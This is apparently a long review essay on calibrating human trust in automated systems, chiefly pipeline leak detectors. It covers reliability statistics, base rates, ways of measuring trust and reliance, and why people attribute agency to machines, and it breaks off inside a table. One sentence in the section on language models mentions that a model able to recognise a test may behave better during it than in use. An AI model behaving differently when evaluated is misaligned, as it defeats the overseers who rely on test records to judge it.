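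Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that the argument still held and complained that readers had wrongly credited them with proposing a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computing had made it possible to simulate very long tests, but this raises doubts about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can detect failures. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

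The more practical response is to avoid needing such software. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, which the 1993 paper cites, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers then have to make up the difference with separate safety mechanisms. An operator needs only modest trust in a program if the plant doesn't depend on it alone.

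### Alarms and silence

Even a well-measured failure rate is not enough to judge how much to trust a particular alarm, because that also depends on how common leaks are. If a detector catches 99% of leaks and raises a false alarm in 1% of the periods without one, then over 100,000 periods, 100 of which contain a leak, it gives 99 true alarms. It also gives 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 periods. Only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms are true, but just one of the 98,902 periods without an alarm contains a leak.

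Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on an alarm. Reliance, in his narrower sense, is going without precautions while there is no alarm, which is more clearly called "reliance on silence". On Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend on how often alarms are correct, and reliance on silence should depend on how often there is no hazard when the system is silent. Trusting that an alarm means a leak is therefore different from trusting that silence means no leak, and the same detector can justify one kind of trust without justifying the other.

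The table shows how the two can come apart. All four detectors watch the same pipeline, with 100 leaks in 100,000 periods.

| Detector | Alarms that are true | Silent periods that hide a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 99% of leaks, 1% false alarms | 99 of 1,098 (9%) | 1 in about 98,900 |
| Higher alarm limit: catches 90%, 0.1% false alarms | 90 of about 190 (47%) | 1 in about 10,000 |
| Catches 17%, 1% false alarms | 17 of 1,016 (under 2%) | 1 in about 1,200 |
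| Switched off | no alarms | 1 in 1,000 |

Raising the detector's limit makes each alarm five times as believable but makes silence ten times less believable. An engineer who wants operators to "trust the detector more" has to decide whether she wants them to trust its alarms or its silence.

An alarm with a 9% chance of being right is still useful. The chance of a leak was one in 1,000 before it sounded, so a leak is now ninety times as likely. If the operator could only shut the line down or do nothing, shutting down would be right whenever ignoring a leak is more than about ten times as bad as a needless shutdown. Usually the operator can check the pressures first, and the alarm is an excellent reason to do so. It would be a mistake either to believe the alarm fully or to dismiss it, although long experience of false alarms makes people more likely to ignore it.

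Real figures can be worse than the invented ones. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, a pipeline safety expert with almost 40 years' experience says 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. This is one person's round number, but the arithmetic makes it believable. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem with collision warnings in cars.

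The 17% in the table comes from a US federal study, reported in SEJ's *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems*, which found that control rooms identified leaks in hazardous liquid lines 17% of the time. The figure covers everything a control room does and probably includes many leaks too small for any software to find, so it isn't a fair measure of a detector. Still, at that detection rate, a silent screen is weak evidence that there is no leak, since it lowers the chance of one only from one in 1,000 to one in 1,200. Silence would be right more than 99.9% of the time, but almost entirely because leaks are rare.

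James Smith, one of the statisticians who criticised the rule of three, faced the base-rate problem when his newborn daughter Casey tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme. The programme had previously produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives. A false-positive rate of zero would have meant that Casey certainly had the disorder, but only one newborn in 250,000 has it. Winkler and colleagues combined the programme's record with what experts knew about the test, estimated a false-positive rate of one in 14,000, and calculated a 5.3% chance that Casey was ill. Using the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000 would have given 1.8%. The bound is meant to be cautious about the test, but here it understates the danger to the child. An operator who used it to judge the first alarm from a detector with a spotless record could understate the danger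 in the same way.

### What breaks the inference

All these calculations project the past into the future, and several ordinary events can make the projection fail.

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. A leak detector's environment may change if the company starts to pump a different oil or runs the line partly empty. A change in the pipe matters even if the detector performs exactly as before. If corrosion makes leaks ten times as common, the detector in the first row of the table gives 990 true and 990 false alarms, so an operator should now give each alarm a one in two chance of being real, up from one in eleven. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI in critical infrastructure handles the normal variation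 in its training data but performs poorly in cascading failures and other surprises. They draw on earlier literature and report no experiment, but their argument agrees with the statistics, because a crisis is by definition poorly represented in the record.

A system can also fail silently, which means it stops working without the operator seeing any sign of it. Alarms in general have this weakness, and it played a part in the North American blackout of 2003. Experience does little to help operators notice, because a broken leak detector's silence is still correct 999 times in 1,000. Silent failures also inflate the system's record, since every undiscovered miss is counted as a success.

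False alarms help show that a detector is still working. The detector in the first row sounds about once in 91 periods, so if it were working, it would stay silent for 270 periods only about 5% of the time. If a period is an hour, eleven days of silence should make the operator suspect a failure. With a detector that never gave false alarms, she would have equally good reason only after about four months. Deliberate tests are a better way to check, and the interval between them limits how long a failure can go unnoticed.

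Backups are less reliable than they look when they can fail for the same reason. Two detectors that each miss one leak in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their failures were unrelated. If both read the same flow meter and the meter drifts, they may miss the same leaks. Writing the software twice does not solve this. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs. They failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and any method that balances volumes may miss a small leak during a pump start. Testers also cannot easily confirm that failures are independent. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and versions fail together once in 100,000, a year of testing will most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who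 then assumes independence will overrate a three-version system's reliability about 300-fold.

Software updates interrupt the record. Most models of debugging assume that a repair works, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, which can make the program worse by any amount. There is evidence that in some large systems, after many repairs, the next one is as likely to do harm as good. Strictly, the count of clean trials should return to zero with every update. That seems excessive when the supplier has changed only the colour of a button and can show that nothing else depends on it. If the supplier can't show this, the old record is evidence about a different program. *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024), a NASA presentation to US aviation regulators, lists among the evidence for a safety claim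 that the software in the field is the same software that people tested.

### Learned systems and language models

Neogi contrasts machine-learning components with physical ones. An engineer who tests a beam under one tonne and then two can infer a good deal about how it behaves under one and a half, because physical behaviour mostly changes smoothly. A limited set of tests on a learned component supports no such inference, and it is unclear what covering all the cases would mean. This problem is not unique to AI. Neogi adapted the contrast from a 2007 report on software in general, and Littlewood and Strigini had made the same complaint about ordinary programs. Neogi thinks the pace of change sets AI apart, since a component that keeps evolving needs repeated evaluation.

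Language models pose a further problem because people use them for many tasks and their performance is uneven across those tasks. If an operator asks an assistant 1,000 questions and confirms that every answer is right, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.3% on the error rate for similar questions. But if only five of the questions concerned valve settings, the bound for that subject is 45%. An operator who relies on the total may trust the assistant on a subject where she has hardly tested it. This is less of a problem with a leak detector, since every trial is about leaks.

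A language model can also give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the error is a kind of silent failure. How much to trust an answer therefore depends partly on how often the model guesses when it could have indicated uncertainty.

Two models might each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly but differ in how they handle the other 20. If the first answers 12 of them wrongly and abstains on eight, 87% of its answers are right. If the second answers only one wrongly and abstains on 19, 99% of its answers are right. A score that counts only correct answers would rate the models equally, but an answer from the second warrants much more trust, just as an alarm does when it comes from a detector that seldom raises false ones.

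A test record supports trust only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test. A language model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than in use, so a clean record is weaker evidence that the model can be trusted.

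## How the calibration of trust is measured

A detector's record limits how much trust it deserves, but doesn't show how much an operator trusts it. To find out whether the two match, a researcher has to measure the operator's trust and compare it with the detector's performance, and the comparison is at least as difficult as the measurement.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See judge how well a person's trust fits a system by the trust's calibration, resolution and specificity. An operator's trust in a leak detector is well calibrated if she expects it to catch 90% of leaks above its size threshold and it does.

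Trust can be well calibrated on average and still have poor *resolution*, meaning that it barely distinguishes good systems from bad ones. Suppose a company owns four detectors that catch 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% of leaks, and an operator expects them to catch 75%, 77%, 79% and 80%. Her average expectation is almost right. But the detectors' capability varies by 49 points and her trust by only 5, so she will probably rely too much on the worst detector and too little on the best.

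*Specificity* is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or time. An operator with high functional specificity trusts the detector to find ruptures but not slow seeps. If she also has high temporal specificity, her trust drops while a pump is starting and recovers once the flow is steady. An operator with low specificity has one opinion of the whole system, which changes only over the long term. To measure specificity, a researcher has to ask about each contract separately, but the standard questionnaires cover the system as a whole.

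### Questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that 89% of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires. The most common questionnaire is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements, such as "the system is dependable", of which seven express trust and five express distrust.

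*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), an earlier report for the US Air Force, explains how the researchers built their scale. Previous questionnaires had started from a theory of trust, but they wanted to start from how people use the word. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English wrote descriptions of trust and distrust and sorted a list of 138 words, which helped the researchers settle on 96. Another 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. In a third experiment, participants compared words in pairs, and the researchers grouped the words into clusters and wrote a questionnaire item for each cluster.

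Words that students rated as close to trust in machines were nearly always far from distrust, with a correlation of −0.95. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. But the correlation is between ratings of words, so it doesn't settle whether a person can trust and distrust the same machine.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 people, who rated trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems after watching interactions with them. A model with a single dimension fitted the answers badly, and the fit became acceptable only when the researchers separated trust from distrust. Spain and others had found the same split in an earlier validation for automation in general. Wording could explain some of the split, since the distrust items are also the negative ones and some people tend to agree with any statement. Still, the split casts doubt on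 the common practice of reversing the five distrust items and averaging all twelve. An operator who is confident about ruptures and suspicious about seeps might agree strongly with both kinds of item. Her average would then be in the middle of the scale, like that of a colleague who has no opinion.

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaires they borrow, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Researchers rarely check whether the altered version still works.

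Newer scales are more specialised. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, asked 752 British users to rate the language model they used most on eight qualities, including truthfulness, privacy, fairness and compliance with the law. They distinguish perceived trustworthiness from trust, which they describe as a willingness to rely on the model. They also describe a scale for language models that separates emotional closeness from reliance, and a nine-item scale for automated systems that measures how well people understand a system and how well they expect it to perform.

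The British scale has high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of 0.90), which means that a person's answers to the eight items tend to agree with one another. Consistent answers could still all be wrong about the model. Few users can observe whether a company protects their data or obeys the law, so their ratings of those qualities may largely reflect the company's reputation.

Trust ratings have no natural counterpart in performance, so nobody can say what detection rate corresponds to a rating of 5 out of 7. A researcher can check that people give higher ratings to better systems, which is evidence of resolution, but cannot tell from the ratings alone whether trust is calibrated. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) accepted this weaker kind of match in their survey of the field, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. They still excluded studies that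 showed only that an explanation had raised trust, because nobody can judge whether a rise is appropriate without knowing how good the system is. They kept 96 of more than 1,000 papers.

### Measures of behaviour

People's reported trust predicts their behaviour only moderately well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which giving users information about an expert system improved the calibration of their confidence in it but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

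Many researchers measure trust by recording behaviour. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two of the usual measures. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all decisions in which a person's final answer matches the system's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed her answer to match the system's. When the answer is a quantity, researchers can use the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by how far her first estimate was from it. If an operator estimates a spill at 100 barrels, the program estimates 200 and she settles on 150, the weight is 0.5.

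Other measures suit systems that usually give no advice. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) list several, including how often people verify what a system does, how often they intervene and how much of a task they delegate to it. The researchers plan to measure delegation with a game in which players share a sorting task with an automated partner that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. Players can change the partner's share at any time, and they regularly report how much they trust the partner.

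Verification is the most relevant of these measures for a leak detector, because the operator relies on its silence far more often than on its alarms. Comparing the readings by hand once a shift could be excessive for a detector that rarely fails, or far too little on a line beside a reservoir. A researcher therefore has to work out how often an operator should have checked, given the failure rate, the consequences of a missed leak and her other duties, before calling her complacent.

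Eye tracking shows in finer detail how operators check automation. An operator who looks at the raw pressure readings before acting on an alarm is probably checking it, and one who looks at them less every month may be growing complacent. But people can look at a number without taking it in, as Bainbridge observed of operators who kept written logs. Heart rate and skin conductance are less direct signs of trust, because workload and worry about other things affect them too.

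### Why agreement misleads

Suppose an aid classifies pressure drops as leaks or harmless events and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Operator A follows its advice in 80 cases chosen at random, and that advice will typically be right in 64 of them and wrong in 16. Operator B follows the advice in exactly the 80 cases where it is right. Both operators have an agreement fraction of 80%, equal to the aid's reliability, so a researcher who compared only these two figures would call both perfectly calibrated.

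Since there are only two possible answers, an operator who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. B therefore gets all 100 cases right. A rejects 20 pieces of advice, of which only 4 are wrong, and gets 68 cases right. She would have got 80 right by always following the aid. Agreeing with the aid only as often as it is right is therefore a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell good advice from bad. Wang and others argued in 2008 that always relying on automation can be the best policy if it is right 99% of the time and a person only 50%.

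B's record is also ambiguous. She may be very good at recognising the aid's mistakes, or she may know all the answers and never look at the aid. Agreement doesn't show which is true because it doesn't show what she would have answered without the aid.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking for an answer before people see the advice and again afterwards. They leave out cases in which the person's first answer agrees with the advice, since nobody can tell there whom the person relied on. For the rest they calculate two ratios:

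- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to right advice ÷ all cases in which she was first wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person refused wrong advice ÷ all cases in which she was first right and the advice was wrong.

Suppose an operator's first answer was wrong and the aid's advice was right in 20 cases, and she switched to the advice in 15 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75. In another 10 cases, her first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and she kept her answer in 4. Her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.4. A perfect score on each measure is 1.

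Neither ratio means much without the other. A person who ignores all advice scores 1 on self-reliance and 0 on AI reliance, and a person who follows all of it scores the reverse. The two ratios add up to about 1 for anyone who switches at random, and to 1.15 for the operator. She switched in 75% of the cases in which she should have and in 60% of those in which she should not have, so the quality of the advice affected her decisions only modestly.

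The same check changes the interpretation of an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which 200 people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system. Without explanations, participants switched to right advice in 30% of cases (their relative AI reliance) and to wrong advice in 28% (a relative self-reliance of 72%). They seem mostly to have kept their first answers, whatever the advice was, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the system's classification, switched to right advice in 39% of cases and to wrong advice in 31%, which suggests a slight ability to tell them apart. The average trust rating was almost the same in both groups (4.45 out of 7 without the highlighted words and 4.40 with them), so the change would not have been visible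 from the questionnaire.

It is doubtful that the low rate of switching to right advice shows severe under-reliance, as Schemmer and colleagues say it does. People who paid little attention to the system's advice were not making much of a mistake. The system was 86% accurate overall, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that half of its advice in the experiment was wrong, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was.

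Later experiments show why the two ratios should be reported separately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, so people became more likely to follow advice whether it was right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that plain-language explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. These explanations also led people to follow wrong advice more often, by about as much as they did for right advice, so the overall gain probably came from following an aid that was right more often than not.

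Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues and ten used an older one based only on the advice and the final answer. If a person is wrong at first, gets wrong advice and stays wrong, the older approach counts this as over-reliance, even though the advice may not have affected the answer. The rates of "over-reliance" reported in two papers may therefore measure different things.

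Asking for a first answer also makes the task less realistic, because in a control room the alarm usually comes before the operator has formed a view. Committing to an answer may make people reluctant to change it. An engineer could still use the ratios in a simulator by pausing the exercise before the detector's result appears and asking operators what they think the pressures mean.

### The cost of relying too much and of relying in the wrong cases

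Raw counts give every mistake equal weight, but in a control room a missed rupture is far worse than a needless check. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure reliance by its effect on the payoff, which can give more weight to more serious mistakes.

They also wanted to resolve a contradiction. In many experiments, people with an AI system do better than people alone but worse than the system alone, which suggests they should have followed its advice more often. Yet in some of these experiments, most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as relying on the system too much.

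Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own. They then compare her payoff with three others. The baseline is the payoff from always following the AI or always following oneself, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the expected payoff of an ideally rational person who sees the case and both recommendations and picks the one more likely to pay off. The third payoff, which falls between the real person's and the benchmark, is that of someone who reasons as well as the ideal person but has to follow the AI as often as the real person did.

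The operator with ratios of 0.75 and 0.4 can serve as an example. She disagreed with the aid in 30 cases, and the aid was right in 20 of them. Suppose that 18 of these disagreements arose in steady flow, where the aid was right 17 times, and 12 arose during pump starts, where it was right only 3 times. The operator can see on her screen when a pump is starting. Counting one point for each right answer gives these scores:

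| Way of deciding | Right answers in 30 disagreements |
|---|---|
| Always follow the aid (baseline) | 20 |
| Follow it in steady flow and never during pump starts (benchmark) | 26 |
| Reason equally well, but follow it 21 times, as the operator did | 24.5 |
| The operator herself | 19 |

The best policy follows the aid in 18 of the 30 cases, a reliance level of 60%, while the operator's level was 70%. Following the aid too often accounts for the drop from 26 to 24.5, and following it in the wrong cases accounts for the drop from 24.5 to 19. Guo and colleagues divide each drop by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is 6 here. Her *reliance loss* is therefore 1.5/6, or 0.25, and her *discrimination loss* is 5.5/6, or about 0.92. Telling her to trust the aid less would address the smaller loss, while teaching her about pump starts would address the larger one.

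Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and others, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to over-rely on the system. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the system too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little, and that nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting them. That experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together, however good the explanations were.

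The method has two weaknesses. First, its definition of over-reliance assumes a person who can discriminate as well as the available information allows. The operator over-relies on the aid by that standard, yet she discriminates so badly that she would get one more case right by always following it. Second, the benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews, because a calculation that treats each case as unique gives the ideal person knowledge that nobody could have. Guo and colleagues used the upper estimate from such a calculation for their main results and confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases.

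### Asking for a probability

Trust ratings are hard to compare with a system's performance, but if researchers ask people how likely the system is to be right, the answers are in the same units as its accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), with 301 people and three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o). Participants read a question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the model assigned, which participants could not see.

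The researchers used two scores. For *expected calibration error*, they grouped answers by stated confidence, took the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. If people are 90% confident about a group of answers and 60% of them are right, that group has an error of 30 points. The second score, the *area under the curve*, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect discrimination. If 55% of answers are right and a person gives every answer a 55% chance, their calibration error is zero, but their confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

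The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, while the participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than chance. The participants were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mostly because they were overconfident. In a further experiment, longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" used for low-confidence answers and "I am sure" for high-confidence ones. People's calibration and discrimination were both better in these cases, although their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

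Some of the overconfidence may have come from the study's design. The researchers chose questions at all levels of difficulty, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants who had seen such models do better elsewhere could reasonably have expected higher accuracy. Accuracy does not directly affect the discrimination score, so that finding is more secure. All three models are now well out of date, and the figures may not hold for current ones, but the method would work for any system that produces a probability.

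A model's own confidence has the same two aspects. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) notes that a model can know its average error rate without knowing which answers are wrong. In the paper's example, a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. A user with no knowledge of her own could do no better, even if she could read the model's confidence perfectly.

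### Sensitivity to changes in reliability

In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 people searched for weapons in 200 X-ray images of luggage, with help from an automated aid whose reliability varied. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted more to changes in the aid's reliability, whether it improved or got worse. This difference disappeared when the experimenters influenced what participants thought was causing the aid's errors. The paper concludes that people learn more from errors if they attribute them to something outside the aid. For example, a screener who thinks the aid fails on cluttered bags learns when to doubt it, instead of only trusting it less, as they would if they thought it was simply bad.

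Lee and See discuss an older result that is consistent with this one. Singh and colleagues had written a questionnaire to identify people prone to complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores on the questionnaire detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7%. A general inclination to trust machines is evidently a poor predictor of whether someone will trust a particular machine too much.

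It is less clear that good calibration leads to good performance. In *Are Well-Calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) gave 155 students a similar X-ray task and measured calibration in three ways: how accurately the students perceived the aid's reliability at one time, how closely their perception followed changes in its reliability, and how closely their trust followed those changes. Only the first measure was significantly related to how well they did the task and how many of the aid's failures they caught. Together, the three measures explained 9% of the variation in performance and 4% of the variation in catching failures. One likely reason is that a student can know that an aid is right 80% of the time but not know which of its answers are wrong, the problem that Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

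### Match and warrant

Measuring trust at only one level of system performance cannot establish that the trust is warranted, because an operator's trust could match that level by luck. Whether a study can detect warranted trust depends mainly on whether the researcher changes the system's performance and measures trust again.

| Instrument | What one measurement can show | What repeating it after a change in performance can show |
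|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | How people feel about the system | Whether the feeling moves in the right direction |
| Stated probability that the system is right | Calibration, and discrimination between cases | Whether the expectation moves by the right amount |
| Agreement or switching | How often people follow advice | Whether they follow it less when it gets worse |
| Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios | Whether people follow right advice and refuse wrong advice | Whether they recognise new kinds of error |
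| Guo and colleagues' two losses | What each kind of mistake costs | Whether reliance moves towards the new best level |
| Checking or eye movements | How closely people watch the system | Whether they watch more closely once it starts to fail |

Even when an operator follows a detector's right advice and refuses its wrong advice, she may not be responding to the quality of the detector. She may be using her own knowledge of the pipeline and have no view about the detector. If the detector got worse on a type of event she knew nothing about, her reliance on it might not change.

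The two X-ray studies varied the aid's reliability and asked about trust, so they come closer to measuring whether trust is warranted than the experiments on explanations do. Participants in such a study also need a way to learn of the system's errors. Those in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment got no feedback after two practice reviews, so their trust could hardly have followed the system's accuracy even if they had been perfectly rational. It also helps to change something irrelevant, such as the colours on the screen, while keeping performance the same. If trust changes, some of it was unwarranted.

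There is little evidence of this kind about working operators. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third used a simulated AI system. Wischnewski and colleagues counted 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies in the 96 papers they reviewed. They also concluded that weak measurement of calibration often makes it hard to tell what an intervention achieved. An hour-long experiment can show how people respond to a sudden drop in reliability, but not how long an operator would take to notice a meter that drifts over two years.

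## Why people attribute agency to machines

When an operator's trust in a system does not follow its performance, something else must sustain that trust, possibly the impression that the machine means to do its job. Operators may talk about their equipment as if it had intentions. For example, if a leak detector sounds every few nights, one operator may say that it wants attention, and another that it has never liked the new pump.

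Attributing agency to a machine means treating it as having goals, intentions or a will of its own. Anthropomorphism is broader, since it means ascribing any human characteristic to something that isn't human. A driver who sees a face in the front of a car anthropomorphises it without crediting it with a goal. A chess player who says that the program is after her queen credits it with a goal, but she may not think it resembles a person in any other way, and she can be sure that it feels nothing.

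### Agency and experience

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters in pairs. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In a typical item, respondents judged whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee. In 2,399 completed surveys, the ratings of 18 mental capacities formed two groups. *Experience* covered hunger, fear, pain, joy and seven others, while *agency* covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Respondents saw God as having much agency but little experience.

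Agency and experience were related to different moral judgements. The more agency a character seemed to have, the more respondents thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). Their ratings of how painful it would be to harm a character correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Someone who sees agency in a machine may therefore be more willing to blame it but no more reluctant to switch it off.

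Gray and colleagues use "agency" for a set of abilities, which is not quite the same as having a will. Their list does not include intentions, and they place desire under experience, their other dimension. An operator who says that her detector wants something draws on both dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, doubt that people divide mental life in two. They argue that the two dimensions may only describe how people tell different kinds of beings apart, and propose three parts instead: body, heart and mind.

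Most people do not rate machines high on either agency or experience. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated many AI systems alongside animals and objects. Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, scored highest of the systems on agency, about as high as a chicken. On experience, many of the systems scored about as low as a rock, and the highest-scoring machine, a robot dog, scored far below an ant.

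### Moving shapes and a typed conversation

People can see intentions in things with no human features. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it twice to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The others saw living beings, nearly always people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman, who hides in a room and then escapes with the man she prefers.

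Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and asked what kind of person each one was. All but one called the large triangle aggressive or something similar. They also agreed about why things happened. The disc enters the house while the triangles are hitting each other, and 33 of the 36 wrote that it went in for protection or out of fear. When a third group saw the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. The pattern of movement evidently affects what people see, so they are not simply projecting a story onto any moving shape.

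Heider and Simmel used a few anthropomorphic words to describe their film of moving shapes, because a purely geometrical account would have been "too complicated and too difficult to understand". Words like "chase" and "hide" summarise many separate movements, so they are useful even to someone who knows that a researcher pushed pieces of cardboard across a sheet of glass.

Conversation is a stronger cue than movement. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations and, in its best-known version, imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence for keywords and turned the user's words into a question or a request to say more. If a user mentioned their mother, for example, it might ask them to talk about their family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months,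 exchanged a few sentences with it and then asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought that such programs could treat patients. Weizenbaum had expected people to see how little the program understood, and their reactions disturbed him enough that he became a prominent critic of his own field.

His secretary was using ELIZA as a confidant, although she had every opportunity to know how it worked. Her request for privacy does not show that she thought the program understood her, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

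### Three influences on anthropomorphism

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed in *On seeing human* that three things influence when people anthropomorphise: what they know about humans, their need to explain and predict, and their need for company.

People know more about themselves and other humans than about any other kind of agent, so this knowledge comes to mind first when they meet something unfamiliar. Young children, who learn about people before they learn much about animals, anthropomorphise animals freely and do so less as they learn more. Knowledge about humans comes to mind more easily when the unfamiliar thing has a human feature, and Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article about Epley's work, gives eyes and a voice as examples.

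Psychologists use the term *effectance motivation* for the need to explain and predict one's surroundings in order to deal with them competently. Someone who cannot work out what a machine will do next can at least ask what a person would do in its place. The need for company also encourages people to think of machines in human terms. Lonely people are more likely than others to see human qualities in pets and gadgets, and people whom experimenters had made to feel lonely described their pets as more humanlike.

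An operator alone on a night shift may feel all three influences, but the need to explain and predict matters most for trust because it depends on how the machine behaves. The theory is hard to refute, however, because it allows that people may think of a better concept than a human one and use that to explain the machine instead. An engineer who knows that pump starts upset a volume balance has such a concept, and may never think of the detector as stubborn.

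### Unpredictable machines

In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) report six studies testing whether the need to explain and predict leads people to attribute agency. In the first, 49 students rated how often their computers went wrong and how much the computers seemed to have minds of their own. The two ratings correlated at 0.52. Another 63 students rated whether their computers seemed to have beliefs and desires, and those ratings correlated at 0.34 with how often the computers went wrong. Annoyance could explain both results, so the next four studies varied predictability or the motive to predict.

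In one study, participants read about gadgets such as Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Some read that the owner can program Clocky either to run away or to jump on her when she presses snooze. Others read only that it does one or the other, so the owner cannot tell which to expect. In a later experiment, museum visitors put ten yes-or-no questions to a robot that, unknown to them, answered at random. For some visitors it said yes and no equally often, and for others it gave one answer 80% of the time. In another experiment, participants watched videos of a robot, and the researchers paid some of them a dollar each time they correctly predicted its next action. The table gives the average ratings of how far the machines had minds of their own or, in all but the scanner study, similar qualities such as intentions and consciousness.

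| Experiment | Comparison condition | Unpredictable machine, or reward for predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of gadgets (32 people, scale of 1 to 7) | Predictable: 1.69 | Unpredictable: 2.02 |
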